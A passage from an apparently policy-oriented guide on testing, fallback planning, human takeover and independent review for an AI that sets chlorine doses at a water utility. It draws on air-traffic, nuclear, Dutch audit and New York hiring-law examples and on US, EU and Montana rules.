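| Simulated pairs of sensor faults | Every pair, in clean water | 4 / 150 pairs | None: testers chose the faults | Three faults at once; water with heavy organic matter |
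| Shadow mode | May and June | 1 / 60 days | 8% of days | Cold water, floods, operators who rely on the AI |
| Night-time alarm drills | One operator on duty | 3 / 20 drills missed the 30-minute target | 34% of drills | Two emergencies at once |

The denominators matter most, because "no failures" could describe 2,000 days or two. The upper bounds stop a small test from looking better than it was. Three late responses in 20 drills is a rate of 15 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be a third. Press officers are most likely to want to shorten the last column, although it should be the easiest to write honestly.

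Tests should also count false alarms. CISA and its partners tell operators to compare the rate of false positives with the base rate of real events. When faults are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose the AI checks the water every five minutes and wrongly raises an alarm 1 per cent of the time, which a vendor could describe as "99 per cent accurate". That makes about three false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year. If the plant has one real fault a year, an operator who ignores every alarm will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

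Below the table, the utility should list every known failure, including those it has fixed. Each entry should give the trigger, the effect on the water, the remedy and the result of the retest. The entry for a faulty sensor combined with organic matter might read: "The outlet level fell to 0.4 while the display showed 1.0. We installed a second sensor of a different make, with an alarm when the two disagree by 0.1. The retest produced 0 failures in 200 simulated runs. We have not yet tested the fix in real floodwater." The engineers should run the retest on data they didn't use to design the fix, because otherwise the result may show only that the fix works on the cases it was designed for.

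When a failure can't be fixed by the planned launch date, the entry should state what the utility will do in the meantime, such as keeping the AI in an advisory role whenever the river is cloudy, and name the person who decided that this was enough.

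## Planning the fallback and human takeover

The utility will switch on its AI with some failures unfixed and probably others undiscovered, so it needs a plan for keeping the water safe while people take back control. The table shows what the plan should settle. Its entries are invented and assume the worst case, in which a bad update or an intruder has affected both the AI and the pump controller.

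| Item | Entry for the dosing system |
|---|---|
| Safe state | A steady dose of 1.0 milligram per litre, set by hand at the pump, with a laboratory sample of the outlet water every hour. |
| Triggers | The pump delivers less than 0.8 or more than 1.2 for ten minutes without an operator's approval; the two chlorine sensors disagree by 0.1; flow or temperature leaves the operating limits; or the operator doubts the AI for any reason. |
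| Authority | The operator on duty may switch the AI off without asking anyone. Only the general manager may allow it back on. |
| Time | At most 2.5 hours from fault to manual dosing, at night. |
| Staff and equipment | One operator on site and one technician on call, because nobody may work on chlorine equipment alone. A pump with a hand setting and a portable chlorine meter. |
| Last rehearsal | 12 June, 3 a.m., 2 hours 20 minutes. The technician's key did not fit a new lock. The utility has since replaced the key. |

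The safe state here is a process that people have to keep running. Many machines are safe when they are off, but a dosing pump that is off adds no chlorine, and closing the tank's outlet would leave the city without water. The plan therefore needs to name the roles and list the equipment involved, as well as provide a switch.

The entry on authority deliberately requires less approval to switch the AI off than to turn it back on. An operator who has to wake a manager before switching it off will tend to wait for more evidence, and turning it back on is rarely urgent.

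Much of this is ordinary practice at waterworks. The Wisconsin Administrative Code, for example, lists manual override of all treatment operations, standby operators for when nobody is on site, battery power for the controls, and a manual that identifies who responds to alarms.

### How much time the plant has

Process safety time is the interval between a fault and the harm that follows if no safety function operates. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, takes this definition from an international safety standard. People have to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act within that interval.

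Suppose the AI cuts the dose from 1.0 to 0.2. We ignore the device that should refuse such a dose, as we did when deciding whether the system needed a disclosure. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) starts by dividing the distance between the alarm level and the dangerous level by the rate of change. Chlorine at the outlet initially falls by 0.16 an hour, so a fall of 0.5 would take about three hours at that rate. But the fall slows as the tank approaches the new dose. In the tank model, the outlet concentration after *t* hours is 0.2 + 0.8e^(−t/5), which reaches the minimum of 0.5 after 4.9 hours, so the process safety time is about five hours.

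The next table compares that with the time people need, first with the current staff and then after the utility cuts its technicians and shares one with a distant town.

| | Present staff | After cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Call-out | 1.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Manual takeover | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Total | 2.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Process safety time | 5 hours | 5 hours |
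| Chlorine at the outlet on takeover | 0.69 | 0.47 |

With the present staff, the technician restores the dose while the water is still safe. After the cuts, the outlet would spend nearly an hour below the minimum, and about 900 cubic metres of under-treated water would reach the city. The AI, its model card and its test results are the same in both columns. A disclosure that covered only the software would stay accurate even after the fallback plan stopped working, so it should also cover staffing.

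The half hour for detection also needs checking. After 30 minutes, the outlet reading has fallen only to 0.92, which looks normal. An outlet alarm set at 0.8 would take 1.4 hours to sound. The utility can meet its target only by measuring the dose at the pump, and even then operators missed the target in three of its 20 night-time drills. In the table, the utility should replace the target with the detection time from its slowest drill.

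The five-hour figure also applies to only one fault at one rate of flow. If the chlorine supply stops completely, chlorine at the outlet falls to the minimum in 3.5 hours. At the highest permitted flow, 1,400 cubic metres an hour, that takes 2 hours 29 minutes, a minute less than the plan needs, so the utility has to speed up its response or lower the permitted flow. It should publish the shortest time for any fault on its list.

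A common rule of thumb for automatic safety equipment is that it should respond in less than half the process safety time. The plan would just miss this, because its 2.5 hours is exactly half of the five available. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls the rule somewhat arbitrary and calculates that equipment meeting it could slow by about 7 per cent a year for ten years before it responded too late to prevent harm. That margin may be generous for a valve, but it isn't for a roster, because one resignation can triple the call-out time overnight. The utility should therefore also publish a maximum call-out time, and keep the AI in an advisory role on any night when no technician can meet it.

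Some processes fail too quickly for a person to intervene. Akintoye and Harrow tried their method on a column in a chemical plant and found that their example faults left operators well under the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends as a minimum for responding to a safety alarm. They concluded that an alarm could not count as effective protection there. An agency should do this calculation before it promises human oversight, because if a fault can cause harm in five minutes, the fallback has to be automatic.

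### A fallback that ran out of time

The failure of a British air traffic system on 28 August 2023 shows how a response can take longer than planned. The system was conventional software that processed flight plans for NATS, the country's air traffic provider. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* traces the fault to a flight from Los Angeles to Paris whose route included two places with the same three-letter code. The software could not process the route and shut itself down to avoid passing bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds. The system had previously processed more than 15 million plans, none with this combination.

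Controllers had four hours of stored flight data. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took 1.5 hours to arrive once remote fixes had failed. The team waited more than three hours to ask for a design expert and more than four to call the manufacturer, which estimated that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. Nobody was in charge of the whole incident. A water utility could avoid the worst of these delays by stating in its plan who is in charge and when that person must call the vendor, even if they still hope to fix the fault themselves.

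The fallback protected people, and the review found no reports of safety incidents as a direct result of the failure. But staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the typical 800 in a busy period, and flight restrictions lasted seven hours. A plan should state how much of the service would continue in the safe state, because "manual operation is available" would have been true of NATS that day without showing how little capacity remained.

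NATS calculated that keeping the more specialised engineers on site at all times would take 102 more staff and cost at least £11.5 million a year. The reviewers accepted that this might not be justified, but recommended matching engineers to demand, with more cover in the busy summer months. They also recommended regular rehearsals across the industry. An agency can reasonably decide that round-the-clock cover costs too much, provided it publishes the resulting response time.

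### Staff cuts and the human in the loop

Agencies often justify buying AI partly by the savings on staff, so an agency may plan to cut the people its fallback depends on. A reader should compare the savings in the impact assessment with the roster in the fallback plan. If the assessment counts a night technician's salary as a saving and the plan still lists that technician, one of the documents is wrong.

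In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, had called keeping a human in the loop "untenable in our industry or in government". Speaking at a conference on 21 October 2026, Rojas said the department no longer had the staff or contract support, so AI tools would have to do the work and report back. Rojas would let them run without a person only with minimal privileges, a strong risk management framework, an analysis of the networks and a buffer zone between those networks and the outside. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping humans in the loop.

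Rojas was speaking about IT, not pumps or signals, and one official's remark is not department policy. The conditions would also limit what a faulty agent could reach. They would do little for a dosing system, though, because a controller that can only set the dose can still set the wrong one. If other agencies are in the same position, those that promise a human in the loop should disclose how many people fill that role on each shift.

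### How well people supervise automation

Even in a fully staffed control room, operators may not notice a fault in time. Automation bias leads people to miss problems that the system fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice.

In a classic experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those with only the instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, attributes the missed events to the aid rather than to general inattention, because both groups faced the same events. The report also found that the aid modestly improved performance when it worked properly. Students are not professional operators, but the pattern is a concern for a plant, where rare failures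 matter most.

A more reliable system can make people worse supervisors. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports experiments in which 40 people did flight tasks while software watched for malfunctions. Those whose software was equally reliable throughout were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose software alternated between high and low reliability every ten minutes. Making the AI unreliable on purpose would not restore full vigilance. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people with unreliable automation still detected fewer errors than people working manually, and notes that experts become complacent too.

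Recent work with AI suggests the same. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which inexperienced radiologists read 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so even they misread more than half of the mammograms when the AI was wrong. This was a simulated reading exercise, and Sánchez treats the evidence of harm as suggestive because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

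The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. The utility can apply this finding by making the AI easy to overrule. If an operator has to complete a form to overrule it, the log will contain few overrides, and managers may wrongly conclude that the AI is performing well.

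Other studies have found benefits from AI support, some in settings closer to a waterworks. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an AI assistant in simulated process control rooms and found that it reduced operators' perceived workload and improved their situational awareness. Sánchez also reports a large Swedish trial in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened. These results are a good reason to use AI for advice, but they are less informative about an operator who watches a controller act alone and has nothing to do for months.

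#### Loss of skill

An operator who notices the fault must still be able to dose by hand. In 2009, the automatic system on Air France flight 447 handed control to the pilots after detecting faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. Investigators listed the lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes, according to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*.

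Measurements of skill loss from AI are mixed. One study that Sánchez reviews found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted it, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes over that period could explain some of the fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent after. For inexperienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, but some inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

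So we can't assume that operators forget their jobs within months. But these doctors kept doing colonoscopies throughout, with the AI pointing things out, whereas an operator whose AI acts alone might not set a dose for years. The utility could run one shift a week with the AI off and have someone inject a false reading at random a few times a year. It should publish how many false readings operators caught and how quickly.

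### What the law requires

OMB memo M-25-21 requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and periodic training specific to the system. It requires a fail-safe only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". A fail-safe is a design that minimises the risk of significant harm when something goes wrong. Automatic safety mechanisms that must act at once don't need human approval, but agencies still have to decide who oversees them and who is accountable for them.

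"When practicable" is a weak condition. An agency that waives a safeguard must normally publish its reasons. But an agency that judges a fail-safe impracticable can argue that it has complied and needs no waiver, so the public might never learn that the fail-safe is missing. The memo also does not require agencies to publish a fallback plan.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more specific. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can ignore or override the output and can stop the system in a safe state. Providers must also enable those people "to remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. Awareness is probably not enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. Article 14 also can't ensure that a technician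 lives near the plant, because the utility writes the roster, not the provider. It doesn't require anyone to publish the plan either.

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is specifically about AI that controls infrastructure. As introduced, the bill contained most of what a fallback plan needs. It would have required operators to be able to disable the AI and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time", and to keep a fallback mechanism, review it every year and test it. The Montana Legislature removed all of these requirements before passing the bill, as the policy news site MultiState also noted.

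The only remaining duty is to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The Act sets no deadline for writing it, so a utility could run its AI for months without a policy and argue that it had broken no rule. The Act also doesn't require a test, a means of shutting the AI down or publication, and a plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance.

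The Act might not even cover chlorine dosing. Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) counts water treatment facilities and pump stations as critical infrastructure. But the AI must also make, or be a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. To write a useful law, a legislature could start from Montana's first draft, change "reasonable" to a number of hours, and require publication before launch.

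None of these three laws makes the fallback plan public, and Montana's does not require one to exist on the day the system starts.

### What can be published safely

An intruder could learn from a published fallback plan how long to keep the operators busy and on which nights help is furthest away. This objection to publishing is stronger for the fallback plan than for most of the disclosure, because the fallback is what remains when everything else has failed.

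In most cases, the utility can still publish the process safety time, the longest response time it has measured, the minimum number of staff, the job titles of those who may switch the AI off, and the date and result of the last rehearsal. An attacker could estimate the process safety time from an aerial photograph of the tank. Other details would help an attacker much more and belong in the restricted annex: names and phone numbers, the roster for a particular night, the location of the manual controls, the steps for disconnecting the AI from the network, the exact alarm settings, and any fault that defeats both the AI and its fallback.

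The NATS case gives some support for drawing the line there. In November 2024, the UK Civil Aviation Authority published the review, including the engineer's travel time, the levels of engineering cover and the capacity for manual work. By then, more than a year after the failure, NATS had already blocked that fault, so publication doesn't prove that the same facts would be harmless before launch. But British officials evidently thought passengers and airlines could know them.

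Deciding whether to publish a plan is difficult when the response takes slightly longer than the system stays safe, such as 2 hours 30 minutes against 2 hours 29 minutes. Those figures would show an attacker exactly when to strike, but residents would be relying on a fallback that arrives too late if the utility withheld them. The utility should lower the permitted flow or add a second person to the night shift, run the drill again, and publish the new times before it lets the AI set a dose.

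## Having the system independently reviewed

The utility's staff and its vendor have written every document so far. They know the system best, but they want it to launch, and they may have overlooked the same things. Someone who did not build, buy or approve the system should now check their work.

A reviewer's independence depends mostly on who chooses and pays them. The table shows the usual arrangements, though laws and contracts vary.

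| Reviewer | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Is the report public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague outside the project | The agency | The agency, through a salary | Whatever the agency holds | Rarely |
| Another agency | Usually the agency under review | Either agency | Whatever the two agree | Depends on the rule |
| Contracted assessor | The agency | The agency | Whatever the vendor's contract allows | Depends on the rule or contract |
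| Standing regulator | The law | Taxpayers, or applicants through fees | Wide, because the regulator can refuse approval until it gets answers | Often, apart from security and trade secrets |
| National audit office | The law, and the office picks its own cases | Taxpayers | Usually wide, but mostly after launch | Usually |

The most independent reviewer may know less about the system than an insider does. A colleague from the next office may know that the standby pump is broken, while a national auditor may never have seen a chlorine pump. A utility that can afford both should use an insider and an outsider.

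### The American and Canadian rules

OMB memo M-25-21 requires only the first kind of reviewer, someone within the agency who had no part in developing the AI. When an agency buys its AI, the vendor develops it, so the official who picked the vendor could arguably qualify as independent, which would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

The reviewer must identify "potential concerns or gaps" in the impact assessment. The agency must add any comments to the assessment file and show them to the official who accepts the risk, so the official can't later claim ignorance. But OMB does not require the reviewer to test the system or to know anything about its field, and the official does not have to reply. Under these rules, a reviewer at the utility could write "nobody has tried this in floodwater", the general manager could accept the risk the same afternoon, and residents would never hear about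 the comment.

Canada's rules are stricter, because departments must publish at least a summary of the expert review before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that experts must write at least two independent reports at Level IV. An expert normally has five years' relevant experience and may come from another government body, a university, a civil society group or a private company.

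The department still chooses the reviewer and pays any fee. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and suggests paying the reviewer's institution instead of the individual. It also recommends reviewers from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work, since each would have a reason to be lenient.

The reviewer first checks the answers in the impact assessment. If some look wrong, the review should stop until the department has dealt with them, because the answers determine which safeguards apply. This is a useful check on departments that score themselves, but it doesn't cover systems that score Level I, which need no reviewer. The dosing system might score Level I if its vendor refused to answer questions.

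The documents suggested for reviewers include source code, test results and the model's settings, but reviewers get the model itself only "where possible", and they don't have to reproduce its results. A reviewer of the dosing system could therefore approve the test report without running any tests.

Publication helps readers, as it did with the visa tool. However, a department that cites security, privacy or intellectual property can publish its own summary, written in consultation with the reviewer. The reviewer has a duty of confidentiality, so might be unable to object publicly if the summary left out the worst finding. The department must also prepare a reply to the review, but the government only encourages it to publish that reply.

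### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power has the longest record of public, expert review before a dangerous system starts operating. In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear technology, set up a group of outside experts on reactor safety that later became the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

The Commission could easily ignore the committee's early advice. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Fermi 1, a new type of reactor planned near Detroit. In 1956 the committee found "insufficient information" to conclude that the reactor could run safely. The Commission granted the construction permit anyway, and its chairman had already agreed to appear at the groundbreaking. After the reactor reached full power, a problem with its coolant melted 2 of its 103 fuel assemblies.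 No radiation escaped, and the committee had not predicted that particular fault, so the accident only partly vindicates the committee.

In 1957 Congress gave the committee a legal basis and made its reports public, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *ACRS History*. Congress separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in 1974, and the NRC took over regulation. Today the committee must review every application to build or operate a commercial power reactor. Its report becomes part of the application's record and is public except for classified material, under the U.S. Code's *License applications* section. The NRC can still disagree with the committee, but must do so publicly.

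A company that wants a licence has no say in who reviews it. The NRC appoints up to fifteen committee members for four-year terms under the U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation*. Applicants pay fees for the NRC's time, which shows that a client can fund a review without controlling it. Because the NRC appoints its members, the committee is more independent of the industry than of the regulator. The NRC's *ACRS 2025 Letter Reports* page lists that year's reports by date, including one on restarting the Palisades reactor in Michigan, and has a column for responses.

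The closest nuclear parallel to the dosing system is at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, where in January 2026 the NRC approved replacing the analogue safety controls with a digital system. The review took about three years from the NRC's acceptance of the application in December 2022. The approval letter, *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (NRC, 2026), is marked as containing proprietary information, so even here some details are probably not public.

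The federal government has recently narrowed the committee's work. An executive order in the Federal Register (2025) directed the NRC to cut the committee to the minimum needed for its legal duties and to focus its licensing reviews on new or noteworthy issues. A plan from the NRC (2025) compressed seven committee meetings on one construction permit into three. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026) wrote that it had embraced this direction and considered it consistent with improvements already under way. Its July letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), mentions several closed sessions with NRC staff over the previous six months. The letters remain public, but outsiders can see less of the discussion behind them.

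A city can't set up the equivalent of a nuclear regulator for one chlorine pump, but it can copy three features of nuclear regulation at little expense: someone other than the applicant picks the reviewer, the reviewer's own report is public, and officials who overrule the reviewer do so on the record.

### What Dutch auditors found

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) is one of the few reviews to test several government systems against the same standard. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one in 2021 with the help of many agencies. It then checked nine algorithms, each at a different organisation, against the list.

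In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court names the three algorithms that met all the requirements. One matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations, another checked the regularity of benefit payments, and the third decided whether people were medically fit to drive. The third is fairly consequential, so it seems that an agency can run such a system properly.

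Most of the failures had little to do with advanced AI:

- Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.
- The migration directorate and the identity data office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what.
- The identity data office could not verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs correctly.
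- The police did not check for bias in a system that forecast where and when incidents were likely.

A reviewer at the waterworks should therefore begin with ordinary questions, such as who has the password to the dosing software. A reviewer who examined only the model could easily miss that a former contractor could still log in.

The Court deliberately looked for systems with a large impact and a high risk, so the failure rate of two in three does not apply to Dutch government algorithms in general. It also chose only systems in use, so its findings came too late for anyone the systems had already affected. Switching a system off also has drawbacks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

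An audit office can usually embarrass an agency, but it can't make the agency fix the problems it finds. In response to the audit, the minister responsible for digital affairs promised to work on the shortcomings, but the Court called the replies from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying".

Later Dutch work suggests that the problems continued. In October 2024 the Court reported on 433 AI systems that 70 organisations said they were using or had used, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024). This survey was much wider but relied on the organisations' own answers. In February 2026 justice inspectors criticised the algorithms that the probation service used to judge whether prisoners would reoffend, according to Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). Here too, the inspectors found the errors after the service had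 begun relying on the software.

### New York's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Although the law covers hiring rather than infrastructure, it provides the best available evidence on what happens when a government orders organisations to publish audits.

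In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, or about 5 and 3 per cent. That search took place only five months after the law came into effect, but a longer one, described in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), took hundreds of hours and had found only 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had one.

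#### Why so few appeared

The main reason is probably that employers decide for themselves whether the law applies. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight can say its tool is exempt, while a competitor that uses identical software but gives the score more weight is covered. The federal memo's phrase "a principal basis" leaves similar room for argument.

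Employers also had reasons not to publish an audit. It might help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants who saw no audit couldn't tell whether the employer had to publish one. Some employers may have been waiting for an auditor, since the profession was new and auditors often lacked access to the vendor's software and training data. Others may have posted audits that nobody found, because the city kept no central collection.

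Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance," meaning that a missing report does not show that an employer broke the law. A resident who found no review of the chlorine software would likewise not know whether the utility had no AI, had decided that its AI was exempt, or had ignored the rule. The utility's list of excluded systems would help residents tell these cases apart.

#### What the published audits were worth

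Gerchick and colleagues report that 96 per cent of the ratios in an early set of 13 published audits passed a common rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. But the law lets employers use a tool that fails, so those with bad results may have chosen not to publish them.

Missing data can also hide a problem. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio of their selection rates is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, which just passes. If another 30 applicants did not state their sex, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the true rate for women would be 40/130, or 0.31, and the ratio would fall to 0.62. The utility could mislead in the same way by leaving out the hours when its chlorine sensor was offline, so a reviewer should ask how many readings are missing and from what times.

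The city did not check the audits well either. The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 companies' published audits, where city officials had found one. Officials had not used their own workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached the right department.

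Some of the 17 may not be violations. Still, the gap suggests that a second reader can find many problems in documents the first approved. The Comptroller could compare the two results only because the audits were public. But publication alone had not been enough, because hardly anyone with the skill and authority to act was reading the audits.

### Objections to independent review

#### There are too few reviewers

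Reviewing the dosing system properly takes knowledge of water chemistry, control equipment and machine learning. Few people have all three, and those who do may already work for vendors. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission's caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half, so each employee had about four times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 in 1970, though a rise in contested hearings may also have contributed.

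Plants that use the same software could save time by sharing a review of it. Suppose the vendor sells the software to 40 plants, and a review takes 30 days for the software and five for the site. Forty separate reviews would take 1,400 days, while one shared software review and 40 site visits would take 230. A mistake in the shared review would affect every plant, so some of the time saved should go to a second opinion on the software. Each plant would still need its own site visit because the tank size and night roster differ.

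Reviewers could also use AI to search logs or suggest tests. The Canadian guide allows this if they disclose it. They should avoid relying on a model from the vendor whose product they are reviewing.

#### Clients capture their reviewers

An assessor who wants more work from a client has a reason to please that client. Gerchick and colleagues cite worries that companies will gain undue influence over their auditors, and that auditors will pick the data that give the most favorable result.

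A client can also hire several reviewers and publish only the most favourable report. Suppose a weak system has a 30 per cent chance of a favourable report from any one reviewer. If the utility hires three who judge independently, the chance of at least one favourable report is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. To prevent selective publication, the utility should announce each reviewer when it hires them and publish every report, including unfinished ones.

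It would be better still for someone other than the utility to choose the reviewer. The state's drinking-water regulator could pick from a list of qualified people, and the utility could pay a fixed fee in advance. Regulators can be captured too, as the chairman's promise to attend the Fermi groundbreaking suggests, but a drinking-water regulator doesn't have a launch date to meet.

#### Review causes delay

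The Canadian guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. Three years, as at Limerick, would be far too long for a chlorine controller that might be obsolete by then. Much of the review could overlap with the utility's 60-day trial in shadow mode, when the reviewer can watch the system at work. Fixing a serious fault would take longer, but that delay would be due to the fault rather than the review.

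Reviewers should also spend less time on familiar systems. Longstreth and colleagues report that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit, interviewed regulators and committee members and concluded that the committee's reviews of new reactor designs were valuable, while those of well-understood reactors were slow and generally not useful. The first AI to set a city's chlorine dose is a new design, but the fifth plant to install the same release could reasonably have a shorter review, limited to its own tank, sensors and staff.

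### What the published review should contain

The Government of Canada asks reviewers to give the date, the model version, their names and affiliations, and their findings, sorted into major and minor issues. The utility should add what access the reviewers had, its reply to the findings, and any issues it has not fixed. The entries here are invented.

| Part | Entry for the dosing system |
|---|---|
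| Reviewer | Two named engineers, chosen by the state regulator. One worked for the vendor until four years ago. The utility paid a fixed fee in advance. |
| Scope | Release B with this plant's settings, the operators' procedures and the fallback. The review did not cover chlorine storage. |
| Access | The reviewers ran 400 simulated days themselves, read all the trial logs and watched one night drill. The vendor refused to show them its training data. |
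| Major finding | Both chlorine sensors draw water through the same pipe. If it blocks, both keep measuring old water and agree with each other, so no alarm sounds. |
| Reply | The utility accepted the finding and fitted a second pipe. The reviewers came back, blocked one pipe and confirmed that the alarm sounded. |
| Left unfixed | Nobody has tested the AI in real floodwater. Operators will switch it off during flood warnings. The general manager accepted this on 4 August. |

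Readers can use the entry on access to judge how far to trust the findings. A finding of no major problems is reassuring if the reviewers ran their own tests, but nearly worthless if they only read the vendor's slides.

The utility can reject a finding in its reply, for example because the reviewers misunderstood the plant or asked for a safeguard that costs more than it is worth. It should then explain why it disagrees, and the reviewers should have the right to add a short response. If security requires publishing a summary instead of the full report, the reviewers should write the summary or sign a statement that it is fair.

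Old reviews should stay online when new ones appear. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers or auditors were posting each year's audit at the same web address, which erased the previous one. If the utility did that, nobody could check whether the item under "left unfixed" had been there the year before.

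## Deciding what to withhold

The utility's file now includes network diagrams, alarm settings and unfixed faults, and the utility shouldn't put all of that online. Existing law offers little help in deciding what to withhold, because legislators have mostly specified which kinds of system to keep confidential rather than which kinds of information. As a result, they often require the least disclosure about systems whose failure could do the most harm.

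### Registration under the EU AI Act

*Recital 55* of the AI Act explains that infrastructure AI is high-risk because its failure may endanger life and health "at large scale", but the Act leaves these systems out of its public EU database. *Article 49* requires vendors to register most high-risk systems in that database before selling them or putting them into service, and requires public authorities to register their use. AI safety components for water, energy, road traffic and digital infrastructure are exempt from both duties and go into national registers instead.

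The European Commission's *Article 71* requires the EU database to be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable, apart from entries on policing, migration and real-world trials. It sets no such requirement for national registers, so each government can decide whether anyone outside the regulator sees its list. On the database's trial site, the Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* promises "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU", but its *Frequently Asked Questions* tell vendors of AI for water supply to contact their national authorities.

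No member state appears to have committed to publishing its list. Finnish officials doubted whether they needed a list at all. The minutes of a January 2025 meeting, the Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 18. kokous* (2025), describe Article 49 as open to interpretation and record the question of whether it would be enough for operators to send their details to the regulators.

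The draft bill that followed, the Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi eräiden tekoälyjärjestelmien valvonnasta annetun lain muuttamiseksi*, took roughly that approach. Operators would notify one of three regulators, and each regulator could set up a register or store the details another way. The drafters rejected a central register partly because a cyberattack on it could expose more confidential information. They also saw no benefit in one, since no regulator needed to see another's systems. That is reasonable if only regulators will read the entries, but a single list would be more useful to residents than three separate sets of records. By February 2026 the ministry had moved the bill to late August, according to the Finnish Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment's *EU:n tekoälyasetuksen kansallisen toimeenpanon työryhmä, 31. kokous* (2026).

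In Germany, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) makes the Federal Network Agency the default regulator but leaves AI used by the states' public bodies to state authorities. A resident with a question about the city's waterworks might first have to find out which authority to ask. While ministers were preparing the law, Sombetzki (2025), in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, called for a compulsory public register of AI used by federal authorities, which would also leave out AI that runs a city's chlorine pump.

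#### What the Digital Omnibus changed

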